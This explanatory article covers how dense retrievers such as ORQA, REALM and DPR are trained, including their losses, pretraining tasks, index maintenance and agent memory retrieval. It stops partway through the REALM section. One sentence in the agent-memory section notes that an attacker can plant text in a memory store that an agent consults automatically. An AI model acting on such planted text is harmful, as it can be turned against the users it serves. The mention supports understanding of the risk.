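# How the dense retrievers ORQA, REALM, DPR, ANCE and BGE are trained, and what their losses change

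## What a dense retriever does for a language model

A dense retriever finds texts by comparing vectors. A neural network turns each text in a collection into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and turns the user's question into an embedding of the same length. The retriever then returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Its best-known use is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using texts from an outside collection.

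A language model holds what it learned in training in its parameters, and changing that knowledge normally takes more training. The collection of documents a retriever searches is easier to change. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built one searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2016 and another from December 2018, and listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. They then asked the same model who held each position, without retraining any part of it between runs. With the copy from the matching year, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the other year's copy, it named 12% and 4% correctly.

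### From a question to an answer

Facebook AI's Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) shows the steps at a realistic scale. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?"

A dense retriever does most of its work before anyone asks a question. Karpukhin and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of December 2018, removed tables and lists, and cut each article into blocks of 100 words. This produced 21,015,324 passages. Each begins with its article's title, which helps when the subject's name doesn't appear in the block itself. A passage encoder, a copy of the language model BERT, converted each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. At four bytes a number, the vectors take up about 65 gigabytes. Encoding took 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and indexing the vectors for fast search took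 another 8.5 hours on one server.

When a question arrives, a second copy of BERT, the question encoder, turns it into 768 numbers too. The index then returns up to 100 passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's. The next model, the reader, receives the question and these passages as ordinary text rather than as vectors. DPR's reader picks a run of words from one passage as the answer. Lewis and colleagues used a model that writes the answer, and a present-day chatbot with the passages in its prompt works in much the same way.

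### What word matching misses

The passage that answers the question concerns Sala Baker, an actor best known for playing the villain Sauron. Neither "bad" nor "guy" occurs in it. That is a problem for BM25, the standard word-matching formula, which scores a passage p by adding up a contribution from each word w of the question q:

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

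Here f(w,p) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |p| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length. IDF(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition can add, and b sets the penalty for long passages. A word that does not occur in the passage adds nothing. The Sala Baker passage therefore gets a score for "lord" and "rings", but so does every other passage about the books and films, and one that also contains "bad guy" will probably score higher. An encoder can do better if its training has given "bad guy" and "villain" similar vectors.

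Karpukhin and colleagues give one example where DPR does better than BM25 and one where it does worse. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25 ranked a passage about British Cycling first because it repeats both place names, while DPR returned a passage about the Irish Sea. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 found a passage naming the actor, but DPR returned the biography of Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor who once played Thor Heyerdahl. The embedding seems to have kept "actor" and something similar to "Thor" but lost the exact name. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that their vectors lack the capacity for rare phrases. Many systems therefore run both methods and combine the scores, as described in the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

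### Dot product, cosine and softmax

The two common measures of which vectors are "closest" are the dot product and the cosine, and they can give different results. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions.

In a simplified example with vectors of two numbers instead of 768, the question is (1, 0), passage A is (0.8, 0.6) and passage B is (3, 4). A has length 1 and B has length 5.

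| | Dot product with the question | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Passage A (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Passage B (3, 4) | 3.0 | 0.6 |

B ranks higher under the dot product because it is long, but lower under cosine because it points further away from the question. Cosine is the dot product of vectors scaled to length 1, so the two measures agree once B is shortened to (0.6, 0.8). DPR uses the plain dot product, so a passage can rank higher just because its vector is longer.

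Search software can find the largest dot product with an index that measures only straight-line distance. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adds one number to each passage vector, chosen so that all the vectors have equal length, and adds a zero to the question vector. In the example, A becomes (0.8, 0.6, 4.90) and B becomes (3, 4, 0). The question becomes (1, 0, 0), which is 4.94 away from A and 4.47 away from B, so B ranks first, as it did under the dot product.

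Raw scores are enough for ranking. Training also needs probabilities, and the softmax supplies them. For a question q and passages p₁ to pₙ with scores s(q, p), the probability of passage i is

$$P(p_i\mid q)=\frac{e^{\,s(q,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\,s(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

The results are positive and add up to 1, so raising one passage's probability lowers the others'. τ is the temperature. With τ = 1, the dot products 3.0 and 0.8 give B a probability of 0.90 and A 0.10. The cosines 0.8 and 0.6 give A only 0.55, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and so can differ by at most 2. Dividing them by a temperature of 0.05 widens the gap and raises A's probability to 0.98. Karpukhin and colleagues found that cosine did worse than the dot product in their tests, perhaps partly because of this narrow range.

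The sum in the denominator requires the most computation, because over the whole collection it would have 21 million terms, and every training step changes the encoders that produce them. Training therefore uses a small selection of passages, and much of the difference between retrievers is in how those passages are chosen.

### Why the passages come first

DPR is a dual encoder, which encodes the question and the passage separately and compares them only through the dot product of their vectors. A cross-encoder reads both texts as one sequence, so every word of the question can interact with every word of the passage, and it usually scores relevance more accurately. A dual encoder has to fix the passage's single vector before it receives any question, so the vector can lose information that the question depends on. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*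 (2026), a controlled comparison, illustrates this with a passage on how *E. coli* resists fluoroquinolones, which answers a question about bacteria evading ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone.

A cross-encoder reads the question and passage together, so it can't process passages before the question arrives. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that comparing 10,000 sentences with one another this way takes 49,995,000 runs of BERT, or about 65 hours on one V100 GPU. Finding the closest match for a new question among the 40 million on Quora would take more than 50 hours, compared with a few milliseconds using stored vectors and a good index. At the cross-encoder's rate, searching DPR's 21 million passages for one question would take about 27 hours, and longer in practice because the 100-word passages are longer than most sentences. Hardware has improved since 2019, but a cross-encoder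 must still run once for every passage in the collection each time a user asks a question.

In practical systems, the dual encoder picks perhaps 100 candidates and a cross-encoder, called a reranker in this role, reorders them. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an embedding model and a reranker of 0.6 billion parameters each. The reranker is a language model that receives an instruction, the question and a passage, and scores the passage by how likely the model is to continue with "yes" rather than "no". Reordering the embedding model's top 100 raised the score on English retrieval from 61.8 to 65.8 and on long documents from 50.3 to 67.3, but lowered it on code from 75.4 to 73.4. Three older rerankers each left the English score below that of the embedding model's own order. So although a cross-encoder has more information to work with, a weak one can still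 make a good list worse. No reranker can recover a passage that the retriever left out of the 100, so the retriever's training matters even when the reranker is excellent.

Comparing the question with every stored vector, known as brute force, gives exact results but is slow for large collections. Douze and colleagues note that no exact method is faster in high dimensions, so most large systems accept approximate results. DPR uses a popular type of index called HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbours, up to 512 in DPR's case. A search starts at one vector and follows links to vectors nearer the question. With this index, DPR handled 995 questions a second in 2020. BM25 handled 23.7 a second per processor thread, but its index was on disk while DPR's was in memory. BM25's index took half an hour to build.

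A retriever can fail to return a good passage because the approximate search missed its vector or because the encoder placed that vector too far from the query's. Comparing the results with those of a brute-force search shows which errors come from the approximate search. The rest come from the encoder, and only better training can fix them.

### Two ways of keeping score

Top-k accuracy measures the retriever alone, by the share of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains the answer. Exact match measures the whole system, by the share of questions whose predicted answer is identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up.

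On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, Karpukhin and colleagues reported a top-20 accuracy of 59.1% for BM25 and 78.4% for DPR. Their system's exact match rose from 32.6% with BM25's passages to 41.5% with DPR's, so an improvement of about 19 points in retrieval accuracy raised exact match by about nine points.

Both measures are crude. If the reference answer is "Sauron", top-k accuracy counts any passage containing that string as a success, even if the name only appears in a list of characters. Exact match rejects "the Dark Lord Sauron" for the same question. It also credits the retriever with answers the reader can produce without the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. These scores are from 2020, and developers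 now compare embedding models on wider collections of tests such as MTEB. Retrieval tests in these collections commonly use nDCG, which gives a higher score when relevant texts are nearer the top of the list.

### Memories of past cases

Agents, which are language models that work through long tasks with tools, also use dense retrieval to recall stored memories. *MemComposer* (2026) describes embedding similarity as the typical method. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) writes retrieval as m = Retrieve(M, o), where M is the store of memories, o is what the agent currently observes and m is what it gets back before it acts. The observation serves as the question, and the agent serves as the reader.

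*Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory of past cases for an agent that gives legal advice, drafts documents and takes part in simulated trials. After each case, the language model writes a short lesson from what happened, and a BGE encoder turns the lesson into a vector. In a later case, the system encodes a description of the current task, ranks the stored lessons by cosine similarity, and keeps the top few that score at least 0.5. The model then adapts these lessons to the case at hand, since two prosecutions for the same offence may rest on different evidence. When the store is full, the system finds the two most similar lessons and the model merges them. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the quality score for drafted complaints rose from 58.1 to 75.5, though part of that gain comes from a separate component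 that checks each action against a list of rules.

A system can search one text and give the agent another. In *M-Plan* (2026), the search compares task descriptions, but the agent receives the whole record of the earlier attempt, including whether it succeeded. The similarity score is therefore a fairly indirect guide to which records will help, because two tasks can sound alike and call for different actions. A strict threshold does not solve this. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) warns that at a cosine threshold of 0.85, the agent may miss advice from an equivalent task described in different words. Letting a language model choose the memories catches more of these cases but requires an extra call per task. An attacker can also plant text in a memory that the agent consults automatically.

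### What counts as the right passage

The encoders learn to place "bad guy" near "villain" during training, which raises the scores of good passages. This requires knowing which passages are good, but many datasets contain only a question and its answer. When the answer is "Sauron", many Wikipedia passages contain the name, but most of them do not answer the question. People can mark the right passage by hand, but this takes time. Zhao and colleagues point out that most questions in MS MARCO, a widely used training set, have only one marked passage, although others in the collection are probably relevant too.

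Lewis and colleagues trained their system using only the probability of the correct answer, without passages marked as relevant. But they started from DPR's encoders, which had already been trained on marked passages. The five retrievers learn from different signals. Google's ORQA (2019) is first trained to match sentences to the text around them, then learns from whether a retrieved passage contains the answer. REALM (2020), also from Google, learns to retrieve passages that help a model fill in missing words. DPR learns from marked passages. Microsoft's ANCE (2020) does too, but its wrong passages are more instructive because they are ones the retriever currently retrieves by mistake. The BGE models (2023), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are first trained on huge numbers of naturally occurring text pairs, such as a title and the article below it.

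## ORQA: learning retrieval from questions and answers alone

ORQA (Open-Retrieval Question Answering) learns retrieval from pairs of questions and answers, with no passage marked as relevant. For example, its training data includes the question "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" and the answer "Zone Improvement Plan", but not a passage that explains this. Lee, Chang and Toutanova introduced it in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), when most question-answering systems retrieved passages with a fixed word-matching formula. Developers could not train this formula on their questions, so if it missed the right passage, they could only fetch more passages.

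Lee and colleagues used the December 2018 Wikipedia, as DPR later did. They cut it into just over 13 million passages, which they call blocks. Each is up to 288 word pieces long (the words and parts of words that BERT takes as input) and contains more than 2,000 runs of words that could be the answer, so every question has over 26 billion possible combinations of a passage and an answer inside it. The right combination is not labeled in the training data. This makes the passage a latent variable, which means that it affects the answer but is not observed.

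### One score for the passage and the answer

ORQA's retriever is a dual encoder like DPR's, with one copy of BERT for the question q and another for the passage b. Two learned matrices then shrink BERT's output to 128 numbers, and the retrieval score is the dot product of the results:

$$h_q=W_q\,\text{BERT}_Q(q),\qquad h_b=W_b\,\text{BERT}_B(b),\qquad S_{\text{retr}}(b,q)=h_q\cdot h_b$$

Lee and colleagues chose vectors of 128 numbers so that the finished system would fit on one machine. The 13 million vectors take up about 6.7 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of the space DPR's vectors need.

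The reader is a third copy of BERT, which takes the question and one passage together. For each possible answer s, a small neural network takes BERT's output at the first and last word piece of s and produces a reader score. ORQA adds the two scores:

$$S(b,s,q)=S_{\text{retr}}(b,q)+S_{\text{read}}(b,s,q)$$

ORQA computes reader scores only for the five passages with the highest retrieval scores. It adds each answer's reader score to its passage's retrieval score and returns the answer with the highest total. For example, if one passage has a retrieval score of 12 and its best answer has a reader score of 3, the total is 15. An answer with a reader score of 6 from a passage with a retrieval score of 10 would beat it, with a total of 16. Because the retrieval score is part of the total, training that raises the total for correct answers also adjusts the retriever.

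### The Inverse Cloze Task

This training cannot start from scratch. An untrained retriever would pick five almost arbitrary passages out of 13 million, and hardly any would contain the answer. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *REALM* that the reader then learns to ignore unrelated passages, which leaves the retriever without a useful signal to improve. General language ability is not enough to solve this problem. When Lee and colleagues started from the embeddings of two older language models, NNLM and ELMo, the systems answered only 4.0% and 4.7% of the Natural Questions test correctly.

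They therefore first trained the retriever on a task that needs no questions. In a cloze test, someone fills in missing text from its context. In the Inverse Cloze Task (ICT), the retriever starts with the missing text, a single sentence, and has to find the context it came from.

The paper's example is a passage about zebras. One sentence lists the animal's four gaits, the next describes zebras as "generally slower than horses" but with the stamina to outrun predators, and another explains that a zebra zigzags when chased. ICT removes the middle sentence and uses it as the question, and the remaining text is the passage to find. Matching the word "zebra" doesn't help because the middle sentence refers to zebras only as "they". The encoders have to learn that a sentence about horses, stamina and predators belongs with a passage about how zebras run. A real question also leaves out information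 from the passage, namely what the person wants to know.

The probability of the right passage is a softmax over the passages in the training batch:

$$P_{\text{ICT}}(b\mid q)=\frac{e^{S_{\text{retr}}(b,q)}}{\sum_{b'\in\text{batch}}e^{S_{\text{retr}}(b',q)}}$$

Training lowers the negative logarithm of this probability. With 4,096 pairs in a batch, each sentence has one right passage and 4,095 wrong ones, which belong to the other sentences. Random guessing would give the right passage a probability of 1/4,096, for a loss of about 8.3. Lee and colleagues trained on 100,000 such batches, or about 410 million pairs, with no human labels.

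In 10% of the examples, they left the sentence in its passage. The retriever can then find the passage by matching words, which is useful because real questions often share names and phrases with the passages that answer them. On the Natural Questions development set, removing the sentence every time lowered the final system's exact match by almost 10 points, since the retriever never learned that shared phrases are good evidence. Never removing it lowered exact match by 6 points and gave almost the same results as BM25.

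ICT alone produces a fairly weak retriever. Before any training on questions, ORQA's top five passages contained the answer to 13.9% of the questions in the Natural Questions development set, according to Guu and colleagues. A later ICT retriever did better but still trailed BM25, with a top-20 accuracy of 50.9% against 62.9%, according to *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* by Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021). They also tried a simpler task, random cropping, which takes two random stretches of the same document and trains the encoder to match them. Cropping averaged 32.2 nDCG over a group of retrieval tests, compared with 25.9 for ICT. The gap was largest on finding duplicate questions on Quora, where cropping scored 75.4 and ICT 27.6, perhaps because cropping treats both texts alike, as the Quora test does. ICT was slightly ahead on Natural Questions,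 with 19.4 against 17.7. *LLM2IR* (2026), which turns large language models into retrievers, also uses cropping.

Karpukhin and colleagues objected that ICT takes a lot of computation and that ordinary sentences may be poor substitutes for questions. They showed with DPR that a retriever trained on enough labelled passages doesn't need ICT. But *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) reports that ICT still helped after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples.

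### Learning from the answer string

After ICT, Lee and colleagues trained ORQA on real questions with two losses added together. For the full loss, the system retrieves five passages and turns the total scores of all their possible answers into probabilities with a softmax. It then adds up the probability of every place where the correct answer a occurs:

$$L_{\text{full}}(q,a)=-\log\sum_{b\in\text{top }5}\;\;\sum_{s\in b,\;s=a}P(b,s\mid q)$$

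This is a marginal likelihood loss, because it depends on the answer's total probability and not on which passage supplied it. It trains the reader and the question encoder together.

Five passages give the retriever little to learn from, especially early on. The early loss therefore uses the top 5,000 and leaves out the reader, which would be too slow on so many:

$$L_{\text{early}}(q,a)=-\log\sum_{b\in\text{top }5000,\;a\in b}P_{\text{early}}(b\mid q)$$

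P_early is a softmax over the retrieval scores alone, and any passage that contains the answer string counts as correct. If the system finds no such passage, it skips the question. Because of ICT, it skipped fewer than 10% of the questions. Lee and colleagues would have expected it to skip almost all of them with an untrained retriever.

The derivative of the early loss shows how it divides the credit. Let P_A be the total probability of all the passages that contain the answer. A training step pushes the score of each such passage up in proportion to

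$$P_{\text{early}}(b\mid q)\left(\frac{1}{P_A}-1\right)$$

and pushes every other passage down in proportion to its own probability. A matching passage that already ranks high therefore gets a bigger push than one that ranks low. This makes the starting point very important, since the loss strengthens whichever matching passages ICT happened to favour.

### When the answer is there by accident

One question is how many districts there are in the state of Alabama, and the answer is "seven". A passage explaining that Alabama has seven congressional districts answers it. Another passage mentions that Alabama is one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. The early loss counts this passage as correct too, because it contains both "Alabama" and "seven".

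Suppose the passage on districts has a probability of 0.20, the one on food tax has 0.05, and no other passage contains "seven". P_A is then 0.25, and the pushes are 0.60 and 0.15. Training favours the right passage only because it already had the higher probability. If the two probabilities were swapped, the food tax passage would get the push of 0.60. The full loss has the same flaw, although the reader can learn to give "seven" a low score when the surrounding sentence is about tax.

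Short, common answers such as numbers are the most likely to appear in passages that don't support them, but this also happens with longer answers. For example, a passage about where René Descartes was born contains the right answer to a question about who developed the XY coordinate plane. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) checked 20 Natural Questions examples where DPR's top three passages included the answer string. In 30% of them, the passages with the string gave no evidence for the answer. The sample is tiny, but these passages were ranked highly, and matches further down a list of 5,000 are probably worse.

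Accidental matches do less damage if something besides the answer match helps to select the passages. Karpukhin and colleagues trained one version of DPR on marked passages. For another, they ran a BM25 search with the question and answer together as the query, and trained on the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. Top-20 accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.1%. *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) added a check by the reader model in a system called DistDR. It retrieves passages for its training questions, keeps one that contains the answer only if the reader model also picks that answer from it, trains on the passages it kept, and repeats the process. Its top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions was 80.1%, higher than DPR's 78.4%.

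The reader's check can also fail. For a question whose answer was Nassau County, New York, DistDR kept a passage about the wrong school because Nassau was the only county the passage mentioned. Still, these results suggest that answers alone can train a good retriever if the system doesn't accept every string match.

### Why the passage vectors stay fixed

Training ORQA on questions updates the reader and the question encoder but leaves the passage encoder as it was after ICT. This is mainly because any change to the passage encoder would require recomputing all 13 million stored vectors and rebuilding the index. Lee and colleagues also argue that the passage encoder needs less further training, since ICT already trains it on the same kind of text that ORQA later searches, while the question encoder has been trained on ordinary sentences instead of questions.

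ORQA can still change which passages it retrieves by moving the question's vector. It cannot move two passages apart, however. The difference between their scores is

$$S_{\text{retr}}(b_1,q)-S_{\text{retr}}(b_2,q)=h_q\cdot(h_{b_1}-h_{b_2})$$

If ICT gave two passages almost the same vector, the term in brackets is close to zero, and no question vector of ordinary length can give them very different scores. This could matter for passages that differ only in a detail that people ask about. One of ORQA's errors seems to fit this pattern. Asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, it retrieved a passage about the first book in the series and answered 2007 instead of 2016. Lee and colleagues attribute the error to the small vectors, which may well be the main cause, but the passage encoder was also fixed, so it could not learn the distinction from questions.

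Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, compared a fixed passage encoder with one trained along with the rest of the model, rebuilding the index every 100 steps. On a set of conversational questions with 68,000 passages, using a loss like ORQA's, summed over the top passages, training the encoder raised the share of questions with the right passage in first place from 39.0% to 47.8%. Each rebuild took less than two minutes. On Wikipedia, a rebuild took six hours on four A100 GPUs, so doing it every 100 steps would have added 1,200 hours to a single experiment. Rebuilding every 2,000 to 5,000 steps was feasible but brought only marginal gains. They kept the passage encoder fixed in their main experiments. REALM, the successor to ORQA, updates its passage vectors during pretraining.

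Training only the question encoder is still common when rebuilding the index would take a lot of computation. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a Qwen3 embedding model, rewarding it for good rankings and correct answers. Average exact match over seven question sets rose only from 32.3% to 33.0%. Karpukhin and colleagues found no gain when they fixed the passage encoder of a trained DPR and trained its question encoder and reader jointly, using a loss modelled on ORQA's. Both experiments started from strong retrievers, so they probably had less room to improve than ORQA did after ICT.

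### Who wrote the questions

Lee and colleagues compared ORQA with a system that used BM25 for retrieval and the same type of BERT reader. The table shows exact match scores on five test sets, along with what the question writers knew.

| Test set | What the question writers knew | BM25 + BERT | ORQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Neither answer nor passage | 26.5% | 33.3% |
| WebQuestions | Neither answer nor passage | 17.7% | 36.4% |
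| CuratedTrec | Neither answer nor passage | 21.3% | 30.1% |
| TriviaQA | The answer | 47.1% | 45.0% |
| SQuAD | The answer and the passage | 33.2% | 20.2% |

These scores are from 2019. In 2025, Cao and colleagues reached about 52% on Natural Questions with a BGE retriever and a 7-billion-parameter reader.

ORQA beat BM25 by 7 to 19 points on datasets of questions from people who wanted to know the answer, but lost to it when the question writers already had the answer. Lee and colleagues attribute this to wording. Someone who doesn't know the answer has to guess how a passage might phrase it. SQuAD's writers had a Wikipedia paragraph in front of them and tended to reuse its words, which is ideal for BM25. ORQA's 128-number vectors cannot record every word of a passage as precisely as BM25 does.

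Wording explains only part of the 13-point loss on SQuAD. The dataset's roughly 100,000 questions come from 536 articles, so a retriever trained on them learns about very little of Wikipedia. On SQuAD questions held out from the training data, ORQA trailed BM25 by only 1.6 points (26.5% against 28.1%), while the 13-point gap appeared on the separate test set. This suggests that much of the loss came from the narrow training data. Lee and colleagues advise against using SQuAD to train or test systems of this kind.

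DPR's results help distinguish between the explanations. Its vectors are six times as long as ORQA's, and Karpukhin and colleagues trained it on passages selected for each question. On TriviaQA, where the question writers knew only the answer, DPR's top-20 accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 66.9% for BM25. On SQuAD, DPR still trailed BM25, 63.2% to 68.8%. Dense retrievers are therefore not greatly hindered when question writers know the answer. Questions that copy a passage's wording still favour BM25, though SQuAD's narrow range of articles makes it hard to tell by how much.

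## REALM: training the retriever by predicting missing words

ORQA learns from questions with known answers, and Natural Questions supplies only about 79,000 of them. REALM (Retrieval-Augmented Language Model pre-training) gets most of its training from ordinary text, which requires no written questions or labeled passages. It hides some words in a sentence, retrieves passages, and has a language model fill in the hidden words using each passage. If a passage makes the right words more likely, training raises that passage's score. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists REALM among the first systems to build retrieval into pretraining.

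In a blog post from August 2020, Guu and colleagues hide the word "pounds" in the sentence "We paid twenty __ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop." To predict it without help, a language model must have stored which country the palace is in and that country's currency. A passage describing the palace as the London home of the British monarchy makes the word easier to predict, although it doesn't mention money. ORQA's early loss would lower this passage's score because it doesn't contain the answer string.

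### Retrieve, then predict

REALM has the same three parts as ORQA. One copy of BERT encodes the sentence x, another encodes the passage z, and the dot product of their vectors is the score f(x,z). REALM searches the same 13 million Wikipedia passages as ORQA, and a softmax over their scores gives each passage a retrieval probability p(z|x).

The reader, a third copy of BERT, takes the sentence and one passage together and gives p(y|z,x), the probability of the right words y in the gaps. If the gaps cover several word pieces, it multiplies their probabilities. The probability for the whole system is the average over passages, weighted by how likely the retriever is to pick each one:

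$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid x)$$

Training maximises the logarithm of this number, so REALM, like ORQA, uses a marginal likelihood loss.

Running the reader on 13 million passages for every sentence is impossible, so Guu and colleagues sum over eight candidates, one of which is an empty passage. This is a fair approximation if nearly all other passages have a probability close to zero. But a helpful passage outside the eight gets no credit, and Cao and colleagues describe the resulting gradients as biased. Their method adds a second retriever that also receives the answer during training and uses it to propose passages. It raised exact match on Natural Questions by only about half a point, from 50.5%. However, their retriever started from a BGE model, so useful passages probably ranked high enough already.

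In an example from the REALM paper, a sentence explains that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a "__ prime", and the hidden word is "Fermat". BERT alone gives the word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. With a passage describing 257 as a Fermat prime, REALM's reader gives it a probability of 1.0. The average over the eight candidate passages, weighted by retrieval probability, is 0.129. Passages that reveal the word can therefore have received at most 12.9% of the total retrieval probability, with the rest going to passages that helped less.

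### How a passage earns a higher score

The derivative of the loss shows what the retriever learns from such a sentence. Raising the score of passage z raises its own retrieval probability and lowers everyone else's. For a softmax, the change in the probability of any passage z′ is

$$\frac{\partial p(z'\mid x)}{\partial f(x,z)}=p(z'\mid x)\left(\mathbf{1}[z'=z]-p(z\mid x)\right)$$

where the bracketed 1 equals 1 if z′ is the passage z and 0 otherwise. The reader's probabilities do not depend on the retrieval scores. Putting this derivative into the sum for p(y|x) therefore gives

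$$\frac{\partial p(y\mid x)}{\partial f(x,z)}=p(z\mid x)\left(p(y\mid z,x)-\sum_{z'}p(y\mid z',x)\,p(z'\mid x)\right)=p(z\mid x)\left(p(y\mid z,x)-p(y\mid x)\right)$$

Training works on the logarithm of p(y|x), which divides the result by p(y|x). The push on the score of passage z is then

$$r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

The bracket compares the probability of the missing word given this passage with the weighted average over all the candidates. Training raises a passage's score if it helps more than average and lowers it if it helps less. The table applies the formula to the Buckingham Palace sentence, using three candidates and made-up probabilities that give p(y|x) = 0.20.

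| Candidate | Retrieval probability p(z\|x) | Probability of "pounds" p(y\|z,x) | Push r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The palace is the monarch's London home | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| The palace hosts garden parties | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Empty passage | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

The pushes always add up to zero, so the upward push on the first passage's score equals the two downward pushes combined. The retriever had scored the passage about garden parties above the first one, and training on this one sentence starts to correct that.

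ORQA's early loss follows the same formula with a cruder reader. If p(y|z,x) is 1 for every passage that contains the answer string and 0 for every other passage, r(z) equals the push derived for ORQA. REALM replaces this yes-or-no test with the reader's own probability, which can take values between 0 and 1. Guu and colleagues also work out the case where one passage makes the right words certain and all others make them impossible. Training REALM is then the same as supervised training with that passage marked as the right one. The loss thus approaches supervised training as the reader gets better at telling good passages from bad ones.

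The last factor, p(z|x), weakens the push on helpful passages that the retriever considers unlikely. A very helpful passage with a retrieval probability of 0.001 gets a push of at most 0.001/p(y|x), which is tiny unless the other candidates are nearly useless. *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* reports that in a system with a similar loss, one or two passages often took most of the probability. Dividing the scores by a temperature of about 28, the square root of the vector length, spread the probability more evenly and improved both retrieval and answers.

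The reward also depends only on whether a passage helps the reader guess the word, so a passage about prices in pounds at a different gift shop could get as high a reward as one about the palace.

### Keeping the reward informative

r(z) is zero whenever all passages help equally, and for many words in ordinary text they nearly do. In "I need to __ water", the rest of the sentence is enough to predict "drink", and no passage about water makes much difference. BERT's usual pretraining hides random word pieces, many of which can be predicted from the sentence alone. Guu and colleagues instead hid names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", because predicting these usually takes knowledge from outside the sentence. They call this salient span masking. They found the names with a trained tagger and the dates with a simple text pattern. Earlier work had found no clear benefit from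 salient span masking in standard BERT training, which has no retriever to train.

The reader can still predict some names without a passage, either from the rest of the sentence or because it has memorised the fact. The empty passage, which Guu and colleagues call the null document, covers these cases. If the retrieved passages only make the reader's prediction worse, the empty passage does better than average and its score goes up. Without it, the score would go up for whichever irrelevant passage worsened the prediction least.

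The empty passage also provides a way to measure how useful a retrieved passage is:

$$\text{retrieval utility of }z=\log\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid\varnothing,x)}$$

In the made-up example, the passage on the monarch's home has a retrieval utility of log(0.60/0.10), or about 1.8, and the one on garden parties has a utility of zero. Guu and colleagues found that retrieval utility rose steadily during pretraining and predicted later success at answering questions better than the overall training objective did.

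The reader's memory can also override a retrieved passage. Guu and colleagues replaced the pretrained model's 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2020. With the newer copy, the model could complete "Jennifer __ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver" with "Lawrence", because the company's article dates from 2019. But it predicted "Thatcher" as the name of the British prime minister with both copies, perhaps because Wikipedia mentions her so often.

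When the training sentences come from Wikipedia and the retriever also searches Wikipedia, the best passage for predicting a sentence's hidden words is the one the sentence was taken from, because it contains those words. Training would sharply raise that passage's score every time, and the retriever would learn to look for exact copies of its input. Guu and colleagues therefore removed the source passage from the candidates. They also trained a version on sentences from news articles, which should have far fewer exact copies in Wikipedia.

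The last safeguard deals with the start of training. As with ORQA, an untrained retriever returns poor passages, so the reader would learn to ignore them. Once it does, p(y|z,x) is the same for every passage, so r(z) is always zero and the retriever can't improve. More training doesn't solve this cold-start problem, because the reader won't use the passages again until they get better. REALM avoids it by first training both encoders on ICT, ORQA's sentence-matching task.

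*End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* suggests how much this starting point matters. With encoders taken straight from BERT, the top five passages contained the answer for only 3.9% of questions in the Natural Questions test set. This rose to 32.3% after ICT and to 41.7% after further training on hidden names.

*You Only Need One Model for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) solves the same problem by giving the retriever a labelled passage. The method hides a name in a sentence, then searches the two passages before and the two after the sentence's own passage for any that contain the hidden name and at least one other name from the sentence. It labels the one that shares the most names with the sentence as the right passage. The retriever can then learn from the first training step onward, but its labelled passages always come from the same article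 as the sentence.

### An index that goes out of date

ORQA could keep one index because its passage encoder stayed fixed after ICT. REALM's pretraining updates the passage encoder at every step, so the vectors in the index no longer match it. Re-encoding all 13 million passages after each step would take far longer than the step itself.

Guu and colleagues ran two jobs in parallel. The first trained the model and periodically sent a copy of its current parameters to the second. The second encoded every passage with that copy and sent back a new index. Until the new index arrived, the first job kept training with the old one. They got a new index about every 500 training steps.

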